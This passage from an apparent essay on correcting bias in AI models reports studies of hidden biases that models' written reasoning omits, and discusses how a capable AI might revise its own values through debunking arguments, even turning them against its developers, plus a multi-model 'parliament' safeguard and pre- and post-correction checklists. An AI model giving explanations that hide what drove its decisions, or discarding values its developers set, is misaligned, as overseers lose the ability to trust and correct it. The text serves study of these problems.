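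Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used a tighter design for hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They gave seven models two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and looked for effects that didn't appear in the models' written reasoning. All 22 gender biases they found favoured women, and all 21 biases involving race or another minority status favoured the minority. These counts overstate the number of separate findings, because several come from one model and differ only in how the application signalled gender or race. The effects in hiring were also small, at roughly three to five percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that overcorrection might explain the consistent direction, and propose settling the question by comparing each base model with its finished version.

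The results also show why a developer can't rely on a model's explanations to reveal overcorrection. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt a serious concern in one and acceptable in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed its decision.

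Researchers have also found unequal valuations of lives by nationality. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred from a model's choices how many lives in one country it would trade for lives in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. This ranking is hard to defend, and it is the reverse of what we would expect if the model had simply absorbed American partiality. Training against Western bias may have overcorrected, but the result doesn't establish the cause.

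Sometimes there is nothing to correct. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) varied patients' race and sex and found no detectable disadvantage to women or minorities in how models assessed pain. The largest difference in rated severity was a tenth of a point. The audit used more than one name for each group. With a single name per group, one model would have seemed to rate every minority patient's pain above a white man's, and a developer who believed that result might have trained the model to take minority patients' pain less seriously.

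### Training a model to respond to debunking arguments

In the cases so far, a person decides what to correct. A capable AI system might also come across debunking arguments and revise its own values in response. Dale and Saad ask how developers should prepare it for such arguments.

One proposal is to remove the arguments, or the premises they need, from the system's training data. Dale and Saad expect this to fail. The premises recur throughout any large dataset, and the system needs the principles behind them, such as that beliefs from unreliable sources deserve less trust, to reason about everything else. A capable system could also find the arguments online or work them out. It might even notice that they were missing, infer that someone had hidden them because they were good, and change its values as a result. Training the system to ignore the arguments has similar weaknesses.

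Training a model to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since anyone could then change its values with an unsupported story about their origins. The remaining option is to teach it to accept some and reject others, but it may generalize wrongly. A model taught that tribal feeling discredits our indifference to animals might also discard concern for friends and family, which has a similar origin. It might use the same argument against its developers, who shaped its values and are products of evolution. If it could choose which arguments to read, it could seek out those that supported changes to its values it was already disposed to make.

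Dale and Saad therefore think it better for such systems to change their values too little than too much, provided that people can correct them later. A safe system could become dangerous by responding badly to a debunking argument, while responding well won't fix a system that is already dangerous. This argument is persuasive for systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, but weaker for a chatbot that developers can retrain next month, because if the chatbot's verdicts are wrong, leaving them alone also harms people.

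They propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral and factual outlooks. In their toy example, one copy of GPT-4 plays a utilitarian, another a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and a third a defender of common-sense morality. The members receive a debunking argument against the belief that premature death is bad, then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament acts only if they all agree, so one member that the argument fails to persuade is enough to prevent the killing.

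This depends on the members making different mistakes. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly voting for a terrible act, and their errors are independent, all three will do so once in a thousand votes. If half of each member's errors come from a cause they all share, all three will do so about once in twenty votes. Three copies of one model with different instructions may well have that many errors in common, which is presumably why Dale and Saad also suggest varying the members' training data and architecture.

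The parliament also has an omission bias by design. If each member independently votes for a good act 90% of the time, all three will agree to it only 73% of the time. Dale and Saad accept that the approach suits situations where waiting is safe, but not combat or motorway driving. Waiting is often safe enough when deciding whether to retrain a model. A developer could require human or artificial reviewers with different moral outlooks to agree before changing the verdict about the friend, but should expect some real biases to remain.

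### Checks before and after a correction

Before changing the model:

1. Confirm that the bias exists. Compare it with how much the verdict varies when nothing changes, use several names for each group, and reverse the order of the options.
2. Say whether the correction is form-only or substantive. For a substantive one, write down the moral judgement it relies on, who made it, and whether the suspected influence could have affected them too.
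3. Choose the target, and how far from it is acceptable, before training begins. "Less biased" is not a target, because it never says when to stop.
4. Measure the base model and any intermediate checkpoints, and keep a copy of the current model. Without these, nobody can later distinguish an overcorrection from a tendency that was there all along.
5. Train a second copy on the same amount of uncorrected data, to see what the extra training does by itself.

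After changing it:

1. Count both kinds of error. If the aim was to stop clearing guilty users, check how often the model now blames innocent ones.
2. Test the mirror image of every case. A model that has stopped favouring friends over strangers may have begun to favour strangers.
3. Give the model a good reason to change its mind as well as a bad one, allow it a full-length reply, and report how often it responds to each.
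4. Read the replies that give no verdict, since the old bias may survive in what they take for granted.
5. Test verdicts that nobody meant to change. A model trained to be less protective of the friend who padded a claim should still object to reporting him for something he didn't do.
6. Have people who didn't choose the target, and who disagree with its authors about loyalty, judge a sample of the new verdicts. If they object mainly to cases that the correction changed, reconsider the target before training any further.
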